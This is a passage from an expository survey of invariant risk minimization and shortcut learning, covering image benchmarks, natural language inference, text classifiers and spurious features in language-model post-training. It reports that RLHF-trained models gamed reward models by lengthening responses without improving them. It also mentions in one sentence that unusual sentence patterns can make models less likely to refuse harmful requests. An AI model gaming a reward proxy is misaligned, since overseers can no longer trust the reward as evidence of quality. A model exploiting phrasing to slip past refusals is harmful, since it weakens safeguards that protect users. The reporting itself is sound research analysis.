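These results weaken the argument that ordinary training is good enough because it scores highest on the benchmarks. They don't show that IRM would do better on well-designed benchmarks, and its results on CelebA and NICO are a reason to doubt that it would.

### Do the environments expose the shortcut?

IRM can detect a shortcut only if its reliability varies across the training environments, even if the shortcut fails in the test. The amount of variation also affects ERM. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results on Colored MNIST with an additional training environment. The methods still did badly on the reversed environment if colour was a good predictor in the additional one, but their worst-case accuracy came much closer to the median if colour was usually wrong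 there.

DomainBed's own results have the same pattern. When the reversed environment was among the training data, ERM scored 72.7% and 73.2% on the other two environments, close to the 75% limit. Colour was right 80% or 90% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, so it was useless on average and ERM learned shape without needing IRM's penalty. IRM therefore has an advantage only when a shortcut varies enough for the penalty to detect it but still predicts the label well on average. Colored MNIST was designed to meet this condition, and there is no particular reason why a benchmark of real data should meet it.

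Too few environments could explain some of DomainBed's results, since most of its datasets have only four. This is a poor explanation for WILDS, whose code dataset has 8,421 repositories and whose iWildCam dataset has 323 cameras, with about 630 pictures per camera on average. IRM still scored half as high as ERM on iWildCam. In the molecule dataset, the problem may instead be too little data per environment. Its 120,084 environments average fewer than four molecules each, far too few to estimate a separate slope for each one.

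### Is the objective poorly optimised?

Some of IRM's scores on WILDS are so low that they probably reflect a badly chosen penalty weight. IRMv1 with a weight of zero is almost the same as ERM, so a search that included small enough weights should have found a model about as good as ERM's. On RxRx1, IRM scored 8.2 and ERM scored 29.9. The penalty must have destroyed useful features there or kept the network from learning them.

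Wang and colleagues argue that the formulas of invariance objectives reveal little about how models will behave as the penalty grows, so developers must find the right strength by trial and error. Trying 20 random settings may miss a narrow range of good values, but it was enough on Colored MNIST, where IRM reached 65.2% once the selection rule could pick out a good network. Better tuning would probably have removed the large deficits on WILDS, but neither benchmark shows whether it would have produced a lead over ERM.

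### Large pretrained models

Pretraining is another possible reason that IRM shows no clear lead over ordinary training. If a network already has features that identify the object in any style, ordinary training only has to use them, and a penalty adds little. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's protocol doesn't account for pretrained weights, which may carry information about a supposedly unseen environment. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, however. Ye and colleagues trained their NICO networks from scratch, because the classes overlap with ImageNet's, and IRM still had no clear lead.

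Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied the question with a version of CLIP trained to match 400 million images with their captions. Before any further training, they scored how closely the model matched each test picture in five DomainBed datasets with a description such as "a photo of a dog". They removed pictures with very low scores, which were often mislabelled, and those with very high scores, which often contained the label as text. They called the remaining pictures well aligned if they scored at least 0.21 and poorly aligned if they scored lower.

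| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Training that includes the test environment | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Ordinary training on the source environments made the pretrained model worse. CLIPood, the best single method, keeps the weights and outputs close to those of the pretrained model. Teterwak and colleagues didn't test IRM. The most similar method they tested, CORAL, matches the variances and correlations of features across environments, and it did slightly worse than ERM. With this model, preserving what it learned in pretraining mattered much more than comparing environments.

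Researchers still disagreed in 2025 about what to conclude. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that ERM is hard to beat in practice, and cites a 2024 theoretical result that no method can fundamentally outperform it under common assumptions. Salaudeen, in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

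The camera-trap results support that objection. On Terra Incognita, CLIPood reached 58.5% accuracy, while a model trained with pictures from the test cameras reached 92.4%. Pretraining on biological images has since helped a good deal, but BioCLIP 2's accuracy still varied widely between cameras in the 2026 tests described earlier.

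## Invariance training for text classifiers

In WILDS, IRM scored slightly below ERM on predicting star ratings and completing code, but those scores don't show which shortcuts the models had learned. Natural language inference would be a more informative test because it has several known shortcuts.

### Shortcuts in natural language inference

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. They were given a premise and asked to write one hypothesis for each label.

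Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that many of the labels could be guessed from the workers' writing habits. One premise in SNLI describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. The neutral hypothesis adds that she does so to provide for her family, and the contradictory one states that she is not taking money for the sticks. Adding a purpose or a "not" is a quick way to write such sentences, so purpose clauses became a sign of the neutral label, and words such as "nobody" and "never" became a sign of contradiction.

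A simple classifier that received only the hypothesis was right on 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label is right about 35% of the time. Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into examples this classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best model they tested that received both sentences scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples the simple classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. Some of that gap may exist because the examples it got wrong are harder in other ways.

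Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign that the label is *not* contradiction. Examples that break the original pattern are also scarce. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that only 1,521 of 206,175 examples in one training split of MultiNLI are entailments with a negation word.

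In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied another shortcut, word overlap. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually entailment. They counted 2,158 training pairs in MultiNLI that fit this rule and 261 that break it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could handle those pairs with a second shortcut based on negation and keep the first.

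Their test set, HANS, consists of pairs with complete overlap, half of which are not entailments. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge". BERT, a pretrained language model and one of the best systems of the time, scored 84% on the MultiNLI test after training on that dataset. On HANS it got at least 95% of the entailments right, but only 4% to 16% of the other pairs, depending on the type of overlap, where guessing would have scored 50%. Crowd workers did about equally well on both halves, at 75% and 77%, so the non-entailments aren't simply harder to judge.

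Other tests had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so it is likely that the pretrained model had the information it needed and that training on MultiNLI did little to make it use that information. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. Its accuracy varied on sentence types missing from the added pairs. For instance, when the added data contained only passive sentences without entailment, BERT got none of the entailed passive sentences right.

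BERT still relies on word overlap after ordinary training. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the non-entailments in HANS that test word overlap. Current large models do much better on such pairs, though overlap still inflates their scores. *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark for deductive reasoning, also has an overlap shortcut. GPT-5.5 scored 88.8% on the whole benchmark and 83.2% on the questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, while the older GPT-4o fell from 65.6% to 55.1%.

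Large models can also answer many MultiNLI questions when words are missing from the sentences. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance accuracy after all nouns were removed, and an older model trained on the dataset kept 72%. The remaining words may hold some legitimate evidence, so these figures are an upper limit on what shortcuts alone contribute.

### Early tests of IRM on text

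The first text experiments copied the design of Colored MNIST. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes one by Choe, Ham and Park, in which the punctuation at the end of each film review, an exclamation mark or a full stop, was correlated with the label. The two agreed 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. IRMv1 came close to the best possible accuracy when a quarter of the labels were noisy, but with clean labels it did much worse than the method the 2021 paper proposed.

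Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, used a less obvious shortcut. The task was to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut was whether a comment concerned a particular group, such as Muslims. They selected comments so that the shortcut agreed with toxicity at the same three rates, 90%, 80% and 10%. A pretrained network turned each comment into a list of numbers, and they trained only a linear classifier on those numbers.

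IRM raised OOD accuracy by 5 to 10 points for three of the four groups, including from 48.2% to 58.1% for comments about Black people. For the fourth group, people with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities, IRM and ERM performed about equally. Adragna and colleagues estimated that a fully invariant model could reach 80%. They chose the settings partly by accuracy on the reversed data.

They then tried to find out which feature IRM had kept, and their best candidate was comment length. They represented each comment either by the sum of its word vectors, which grows with length, or by the average, which doesn't. IRM's OOD accuracy was 62.3% with the sum but 50.0% with the average, the same as guessing. The link between length and toxicity could well be stable across the training environments, but length doesn't make a comment toxic, and it would be a poor guide on a site that limits comment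 length.

The evidence for length is only suggestive. Averaging also greatly shrinks the numbers that represent the words, which makes them harder to use for a classifier with a penalty on large weights.

### From artificial letters to real sentence pairs

These experiments trained small classifiers. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) instead trained all of BERT with IRMv1 and made the data more realistic in stages.

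The first experiment used a toy version of natural language inference and a very small network. The premise and the hypothesis were each a single letter, a or b, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if the letters matched. Some of the training labels were flipped, and each example had an added letter, c or d, which agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the test data, the added letter always disagreed with the label, and no labels were flipped. ERM got every test example wrong, and IRM got every one right.

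The second stage used real sentence pairs from SNLI, with an artificial marker in front of each hypothesis. Each label had its own marker, and the marker matched the pair's label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the marker was always wrong, ERM's accuracy was 79.2% and IRM's was 83.5%. A reference model trained without markers scored 88.9%, so IRM recovered a little under half of the accuracy that ERM lost to the shortcut.

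ERM did far better here than on the letters because the sentences were informative. The reference model's accuracy was about 90%, while the marker was right only 80% of the time on average. ERM could therefore lower its training error by using the sentences, which left less for IRM to correct.

For the third stage, Dranker and colleagues used the shortcuts already present in the data. They trained a model on the shortcut alone, for example on just the hypothesis, and used its predictions to sort the examples. Where it was confident and right, the example followed the shortcut, and where it was confident and wrong, the example contradicted it. They then drew two environments in which 70% and 90% of the examples with a shortcut followed it. (Grunenwald and colleagues describe these environments as MultiNLI's natural genres, but Dranker and colleagues constructed them in this way.)

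| Data and shortcut | Test examples | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, added letter | Added letter always wrong | 0% | 100% |
| SNLI, added marker | Marker always wrong | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| SNLI, clues in the hypothesis | Contradict the shortcut | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| MultiNLI, word overlap | Contradict the shortcut | 62.7 | 64.1 |

The last row gives F1 scores. IRM's gains on the natural shortcuts are small compared with the standard deviations between runs, which were 2.3 points on SNLI and 3.9 on MultiNLI. IRM also lost 6 points on the SNLI examples that follow the shortcut and about 2 on those with no shortcut. Part of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because human annotators disagreed more often about the examples that contradict the shortcut.

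Training a model with IRM to ignore word overlap gave worse results on HANS than ERM did. The results for each label help explain why. IRM's gain on MultiNLI came from entailments with little overlap, which a model that relies on overlap tends to reject. On non-entailments with high overlap, the kind that HANS tests, IRM was slightly worse than ERM. Penalising reliance on overlap can therefore make a model less likely to reject low-overlap entailments but more likely to accept high-overlap non-entailments.

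Dranker and colleagues then varied three properties of the data. IRM lost its advantage when fewer examples contained the shortcut, when the shortcut matched the label less often, or when there was less training data. Some runs on the smaller datasets collapsed to near-chance accuracy even on the training data. A developer could detect and discard those runs without any OOD data, but would have to do extra training runs.

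### Shortcuts of three origins

Grunenwald and colleagues report the most favourable results for IRM on text. They tested whether the origin of a shortcut affects how well IRM removes it, using the three origins from the first section: a feature produced by the label, a common cause, and selection.

The classifiers used DistilBERT, a pretrained language model that is a smaller version of BERT with about 66 million weights. DistilBERT turned each text into 768 numbers, and a linear layer computed the prediction from them. Training changed only the linear layer, so ERM and IRMv1 adjusted the same weights and differed only in the objective.

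There were three tasks: deciding whether readers found a book review helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. For each task they created all three kinds of shortcut:

- **Produced by the label.** They inserted a word that depended on the label, such as "pine" or "ash", before every "the", "of" and similar word. It matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They also made 20% of the training labels wrong.
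- **Common cause.** A hidden variable altered some of the training labels, and the inserted word indicated the value of that variable. The word was wrong 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection.** They inserted nothing and kept mostly examples that fitted a pattern, such as long romances and short thrillers. These made up 70% of one environment and 90% of the other.

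The test data fully reversed each shortcut, so every romance was short and every thriller was long. The table gives OOD accuracy for ERM first, then IRM.

| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by the label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

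IRM did better in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data that resembled the training data, it did worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because it dropped a feature that was still useful there.

Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by OOD accuracy, but this doesn't explain the largest gains. With 20% label noise and word shortcuts produced by the label, invariance training beat ERM by more than 30 points on all three tasks at every λ they tried between 50 and 125.

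The common-cause results are less certain. In the search over λ, ERM was more accurate than IRM in all twelve common-cause comparisons, although the paper's text says IRM was consistently ahead. The paper doesn't explain how ERM's lead here fits with the gains in the main results.

Label noise made ERM rely more on the shortcut, as it did on Colored MNIST. On the book reviews with inserted words, raising the noise from 0% to 25% cut ERM's OOD accuracy from 41.2% to 6.1%, while IRM with λ = 100 stayed at about 67%. With clean labels, ERM beat IRM on the news topics, by 80.7% to 73.3%. The topic of a news article is usually clear from its text, so ERM could rely less on the shortcut.

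### How different the environments must be

Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the gap between the two environments in how often the shortcut agreed with the label. For two of the three origins, they kept the average agreement at 85% and widened the gap, up to cases such as 75% and 95%. With no gap, IRM behaves like ERM. A small gap often began to reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut, and OOD accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

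The two-bit version of Colored MNIST gives a reason for the gradual rise. For a predictor that uses only colour, the slope in each environment is proportional to the gap, and the penalty is proportional to the slope squared. Halving the gap cuts the penalty to a quarter, so λ must be four times as large to have the same effect. If IRM does nothing on two similar sources, a developer may need a larger λ, but with limited data this also magnifies the effect of chance differences in the stable features.

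### Gender in biographies

Inserted words are an unusually clean shortcut, so Grunenwald and colleagues ran a test on Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The model had to distinguish a mostly male profession from a mostly female one. It did not receive gender as a separate input, but the names and pronouns in the biographies reveal it.

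They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's majority 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test set, gender never matched the majority, so all the nurses were men, for example. They flipped a quarter of the training labels to make gender competitive, as a predictor, with the words that describe the job. They set λ to 1,000.

Mean OOD accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM, and accuracy improved for every pair. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, where the job descriptions are hard to tell apart and gender is more useful to a classifier. Average accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five most similar pairs and from 58.4% to 85.3% for the five least similar.

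IRM didn't always remove the shortcut. On attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, its accuracy was 47.1%, far above ERM's 8.4% but still worse than guessing. The results for DJs and paralegals varied so much between runs that the 6.6-point gain could be due to chance.

The test also overstates how much such data harms ordinary training. In a six-profession version, which was run only once, ERM's OOD accuracy was 70.6%, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed the reversed gender cue. When the professions came from different fields, the words about the job were usually enough to identify the profession.

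### Actors' names in film reviews

The last test used a shortcut that the pretrained model might already connect with the task. Grunenwald and colleagues put Morgan Freeman's name into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's into negative ones, using a procedure from *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) that replaces people's names in reviews with those of chosen actors. About 5% of the training reviews received a name, which matched the review's sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other.

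They tested each model on unchanged reviews, on reviews with the matching name, and on reviews with the misleading one.

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Matching name | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Misleading name | 57.4% | 67.1% |

A misleading name lowered ERM's accuracy by about 19 points relative to the unchanged reviews, and IRM's by about 5. But IRM was also less accurate across all the test reviews, at 70.4% against ERM's 73.9%. With λ = 10, IRM's overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly above ERM's, but a misleading name still reduced accuracy by about 15 points.

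The 5-point figure at λ = 100 averages two opposite effects, so it makes the model look more invariant than it was. Putting Morgan Freeman's name into negative reviews lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while putting Adam Sandler's into positive reviews raised it by 5.1 points. In those positive reviews, the model had begun to treat Sandler's name as a sign of positive rather than negative sentiment. At λ = 75, the effect on positive reviews was almost zero, but accuracy on negative reviews still fell by 12.4 points. No single penalty weight removed both effects, perhaps because DistilBERT had learned different associations for the two actors.

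The best λ also depended on how common the names were. When a quarter of the training reviews contained a name, ERM relied on names more heavily, and λ = 50 improved overall accuracy by about a point while reducing the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name from 29 points to 11.5. This agrees with Dranker and colleagues' finding that IRM helps more when many examples contain the shortcut.

The table also shows that IRM's advantage depends on a strong reversal. On reviews that contain one of the names, ERM is more accurate than IRM with λ = 100 when the name agrees with the sentiment more than about 40% of the time. ERM would therefore still be more accurate if the name became uninformative, agreeing half the time. The other tests in the study reversed the shortcut completely, which is the most favourable case for IRM.

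### Training one layer or the whole model

The shortcut was equally strong in the SNLI experiment with markers and in Grunenwald and colleagues' experiment with inserted words. Both had 70% and 90% agreement in training and none in testing. IRM improved on ERM by about 4 points in the first experiment and by 38 to 58 points in the second. Label noise explains part of the difference, since it made ERM do much worse in the second experiment and left more room for improvement.

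How much of the model is trained may account for another part. A linear layer on 768 fixed numbers can't memorise the labels of tens of thousands of texts, so it can't make the IRMv1 penalty vanish by memorising them. BERT can memorise far more when all of it is trained. A frozen encoder also preserves any useful features from pretraining, so IRM only has to weight them. When the whole model is trained, the penalty can damage those features, as it may have done in the collapsed runs on small datasets.

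Nobody has repeated the frozen-encoder tests with a fully trained encoder to separate these explanations. Grunenwald and colleagues list this as future work, along with naturally occurring environments. Their results show that IRM can find a more stable combination of features that a language model already has, when someone has arranged the data to expose the shortcut, but not what IRM does to the features when the whole model is trained.

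## How language models tie content to its context

Each classifier in the previous section predicted one label for a whole text. A language model first learns a different task, in which the target is the next token (a word or a piece of a word) and the input is everything before it. Ordinary training minimises the average of

−log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

over all positions in the training text. Every token is a target once and then becomes context for the tokens after it. Developers pool text from websites, books and computer code, usually without labelling each passage by its source, so IRM has no environments to compare unless someone constructs them.

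Much of a language model's dependence on context is correct. A contract is likely to continue with "shall" after "the party of the first part", and a model that ignored the legal register would predict the next word badly. It made sense for an image classifier to ignore the pasture when identifying a cow, but a language model needs most of the context to predict text well.

### One question in several styles

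When a language model states the boiling point of water at sea level, the unit and wording should depend on the style of the surrounding text, but the temperature should not. An American recipe would give 212 °F, a chemistry textbook 100 °C, and a contract perhaps "one hundred degrees Celsius". If the model answers 100 °C when asked in formal English and 90 °C when asked in slang, the temperature it gives wrongly depends on style.

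Write Q for the question, S for the style, C for the content of the answer and F for its form. The log-probability of the answer then splits into two parts:

log p(C, F | Q, S) = log p(C | Q, S) + log p(F | C, Q, S)

The style belongs in the part for the form, but the training loss adds the two parts together, so using the style lowers the loss wherever it helps to predict the training text, in either part. Suppose half the pages that answer the question are informal and half are textbooks. The answer is 90 °C on 30% of the informal pages and in 1% of the textbooks, and 100 °C everywhere else. The average loss on the content is then 0.62 bits if the model ignores the style and 0.48 bits if it uses it. The model that uses the style predicts the text better, but if it draws its answers from these probabilities, it gives people who ask informally the wrong temperature about twice as often as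 the other model would.

In a more extreme example from Lopez-Paz, repeating "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough in the training text makes a model more likely to answer "Berlin", even if every other source contradicts it. The pooled loss depends on how often a statement occurs, not on how many independent sources agree with it.

If a model's answer changes with the style of the prompt, the model is sensitive to the prompt, but it isn't necessarily relying on a spurious feature. It may have given several answers similar probabilities, or the new wording may have changed the question. To show that the model relies on a spurious feature, researchers also need to find a matching correlation in the training data. The best evidence comes from changing that data, retraining the model, and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

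### A question format that brings denials

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of evidence in *Chunky Post-Training*. Post-training is the stage that turns a model of raw text into an assistant. Developers combine many datasets for this stage, each meant to teach one behaviour, but a dataset can also link that behaviour to an accidental feature of its prompts.

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, said this was incorrect and then stated, "The correct answer is 5+8=13." The model had the right sum, so something in the form of the question probably triggered the denial. An automated search by Murray and colleagues found other misplaced behaviours in models from four companies, such as writing unrequested code. Most of these failures persisted after small changes in wording. But the researchers had no access to the models' training data,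 so their results show only that the models are sensitive to the prompt.

Murray and colleagues could investigate further with Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its post-training data. In about 250 of the examples, a user asks when somebody invented something they did not invent, such as James Watt and the airplane, and the correct reply is a denial. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly denied that he had. Murray and colleagues then trained models on varying numbers of these examples and of correctly answered questions about real inventions. Removing examples of false inventions or adding examples of real ones reduced the mistaken denials, and every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The question format was therefore a spurious feature that the training data had caused the model to rely on.

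A second case in Tülu 3 involves LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. In one of its mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. In the same dataset, 65% of the answers use sympy, a software library that the model cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it made up the library's output. Further training on mathematics, with rewards for correct answers, did not remove the effect. Murray and colleagues did not retrain the model without the dataset in this case, so the evidence for the cause is good but less direct.

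### Human labels and missing words

In the dialogue at the end of the IRM paper, Arjovsky and colleagues also predict where ordinary training (ERM) should work. If several annotators have to agree on a label, the label is almost a fixed function of the input. They expect this function to be much the same in every environment, which gives ERM a good chance of success. They are less optimistic about using ERM to predict parts of the input from other parts, as BERT does when it fills in missing words. Such problems may be anti-causal, so the relation between input and target may vary between environments, and looking for invariance may help.

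Next-token prediction fits neither description exactly. A writer chooses each word knowing the earlier ones, so the earlier words are among the causes of the next, much as an image is a cause of the annotator's label. But the writer's subject, beliefs and audience influence all of the words, so the earlier words also predict the next one by indicating what kind of text it belongs to. The strength of this second link depends on the mix of texts.

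Suppose "The bank was" continues with "closed" 50% of the time in financial news and 5% of the time in guides to rivers. If 90% of the passages with these words come from the news, the next word is "closed" 45.5% of the time. If only 10% do, it is "closed" 9.5% of the time. With such a short context, the relation between the context and the next word varies between collections of text, as one would expect from the 2019 argument.

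A longer context largely removes this variation. If the previous paragraph discussed interest rates, the passage almost certainly comes from the news, and the proportion of river guides in the collection no longer matters. The context then identifies the environment, so a model should use it to predict the next word.

This also leaves IRM with little to check, because its condition compares environments only at feature values that occur in more than one of them, and a long passage rarely occurs in two sources. To make the condition informative, someone has to choose what to leave out, for example by comparing answers to the same question across styles. That means deciding which kinds of dependence are wanted.

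The dialogue also describes a case in which ERM can find an invariant predictor by itself. If some function in the model's class makes no errors in any environment, low training error across very many environments leads towards it. Lopez-Paz considers a similar objection to his own position, that with enough data a model would see every correlation in every environment, and replies that the world keeps producing new environments. Language poses a further difficulty because most passages have several reasonable continuations, so no model can predict every next token with certainty. Any cue that narrows the options lowers the loss, as colour did when the labels in Colored MNIST were noisy.

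Even when the relation between question and answer is stable, ordinary training may learn an easier rule that also fits the data. Whether Franklin invented the lightning rod doesn't vary between environments, and the 250 denials in Tülu 3's data were all correct. The model still learned to respond to the format, which fitted those examples equally well and is probably the simpler feature.

### Sentence structure and subject

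Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether language models associate a sentence's grammatical structure with its topic. They used facts derived from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works, such as the country a city belongs to or the genre of a film. Each of 17 kinds of fact had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech such as verb, adverb, verb. One sentence for countries said that the subject "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the country.

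They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 such sentences. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset.) They then had the models complete new sentences. Some of these sentences kept the usual pattern for that kind of fact but replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech. Others used a pattern from a different domain, such as the genre pattern in a sentence about a city and its country. The table gives accuracy for the versions already trained to follow instructions.

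| Model size (weights) | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, antonyms | Usual pattern, random words | Pattern from another domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 24% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 22% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 13% | 40% |

Breaking the pairing lowered accuracy by 41 to 54 percentage points, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Memorising which names go together would have worked with any grammatical pattern, so the models had not simply done that. Accuracy was low when random words filled the pattern, so the pattern was not enough by itself. Replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference, which suggests to Shaib and colleagues that structure can override meaning.

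The experiment's design makes that last conclusion less certain. Shaib and colleagues worded every sentence as a vague association between two things to avoid giving clues about the subject, so the sentence pattern was the main indication of which fact to supply. A model given a city and the pattern for genres has no clear instruction to name the country. The experiment does establish that the models learned the pairing in the training data and depended on it, but it is weaker evidence that they would ignore a question that clearly specified which fact to give.

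Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions built from a fixed set of templates. One task was to judge the sentiment of tweets. They counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with the template's original wording, and as cross-domain if it did not. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. OLMo-2 with 7 billion weights was 85% accurate on in-domain templates and 48% accurate on cross-domain ones, while GPT-4o was 69% and 36% accurate.

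Part of this gap follows from how Shaib and colleagues sorted the templates, because a model that fails with the original wording will often fail with synonyms too. They call their explanation speculative for GPT-4o because they could not confirm that its training data included FlanV2. These results show that models are sensitive to the wording of an instruction, but they don't establish the cause. Shaib and colleagues also report that using sentence patterns from another domain can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

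### Length as a sign of quality

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in post-training. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give a higher score r to the response they chose. Its usual loss for one pair is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model can use no other feature. The loss is lowest when the longer response scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Giving length some credit is then correct under ERM.

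The difficulty comes in the next stage, reinforcement learning, when the language model learns to write responses that score well. Long responses in the comparisons may have been long because they were thorough, but the language model can now make responses longer without making them more thorough. This resembles an intervention on X₂ in Example 1, which changes an effect of the target without changing the target.

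Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the effect in three settings and found that the increase in reward came largely from longer responses. When they replaced the reward model with a reward based on length alone, they reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the earlier fine-tuned models. After testing many ways to counter the effect, they identified its main source as the reward models, which easily pick up a length bias from the preference data.

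*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between length and reward in a separate test on 4,000 responses. This is weaker evidence than the training experiments, because the correlation would also appear if longer responses really were better. The length-only result could also mean either that longer responses were more useful or that the evaluation favoured length, as the reward model did. In either case, a rising reward was poor evidence that anything except length had changed. Overall, there is a good case that the reward models relied on a spurious feature, because the preference data contained the correlation and the models learned it in training.

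Later work treats length the same way. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes length bias to spurious correlations in the training data, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) estimates the relation between length and reward instead of assuming it is linear.

The 2019 argument for expecting ERM to do well on human labels requires those labels to be nearly a fixed function of the input. Preferences are also human labels, but two people can reasonably prefer different responses, which leaves more room for a cue such as length.

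Other post-training methods can pick up shortcuts too. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn directly from preferences, using artificial tasks in which either 10% or 90% of the data contained a spurious pattern. The models often, but not always, did worse at 90%, and no method was best on every task.

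### Training with a prompt that requests the trait

Fine-tuning can also tie a behaviour to the prompt that accompanied it in training. In 2025, two groups used this effect in a technique they agreed to call inoculation prompting. The developer adds a request for an unwanted trait to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers in capitalised Spanish. Without an added instruction, the model learned to answer unrelated questions in the same way. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was to capitalise instead, the model later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

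The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. As in the account of gradient starvation, the size of the cross-entropy gradient is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct word. If the instruction already raises the probability of a Spanish word to 0.99, the gradient is only 0.01, so the example does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. Tan and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions didn't have this effect, which fits the explanation.

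Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to a spurious correlation. They fine-tuned the open model Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews with the tag "ambiance" always scored 3 or 4 and the others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this. Telling the model during training that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment greatly improved its accuracy on the reversed data. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, while instructions about food or shoe size did much worse.

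This experiment shows reliance on a spurious feature, because the researchers created the correlation, reversed it and compared the result with a model trained without the correlation. Unlike IRM, this remedy needs no environments, but somebody has to know the shortcut and describe it.

Wichers and colleagues also sketch a formula for the strength of the trait after training, when the instruction is absent:

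trait afterwards = b + k · (t − e)

Here b is the strength of the trait in the original model without the instruction, e is its strength in that model with the instruction, and t is its strength in the training data. The factor k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. If b = 5, e = 80 and t = 90 on a scale of 100, and k = 1, the trait ends at 15, whereas ordinary training would bring it to 90. An irrelevant instruction leaves e at 5, so the trait still reaches 90.

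In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1. The formula also helps explain a failure in which an instruction to be playful stopped the model from becoming more playful but also kept it from learning empathy, probably because playful responses tend to be empathetic too. Another problem is that the original model may not follow the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this often happened with instructions to behave harmfully.

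### Which prompts bring the trait back

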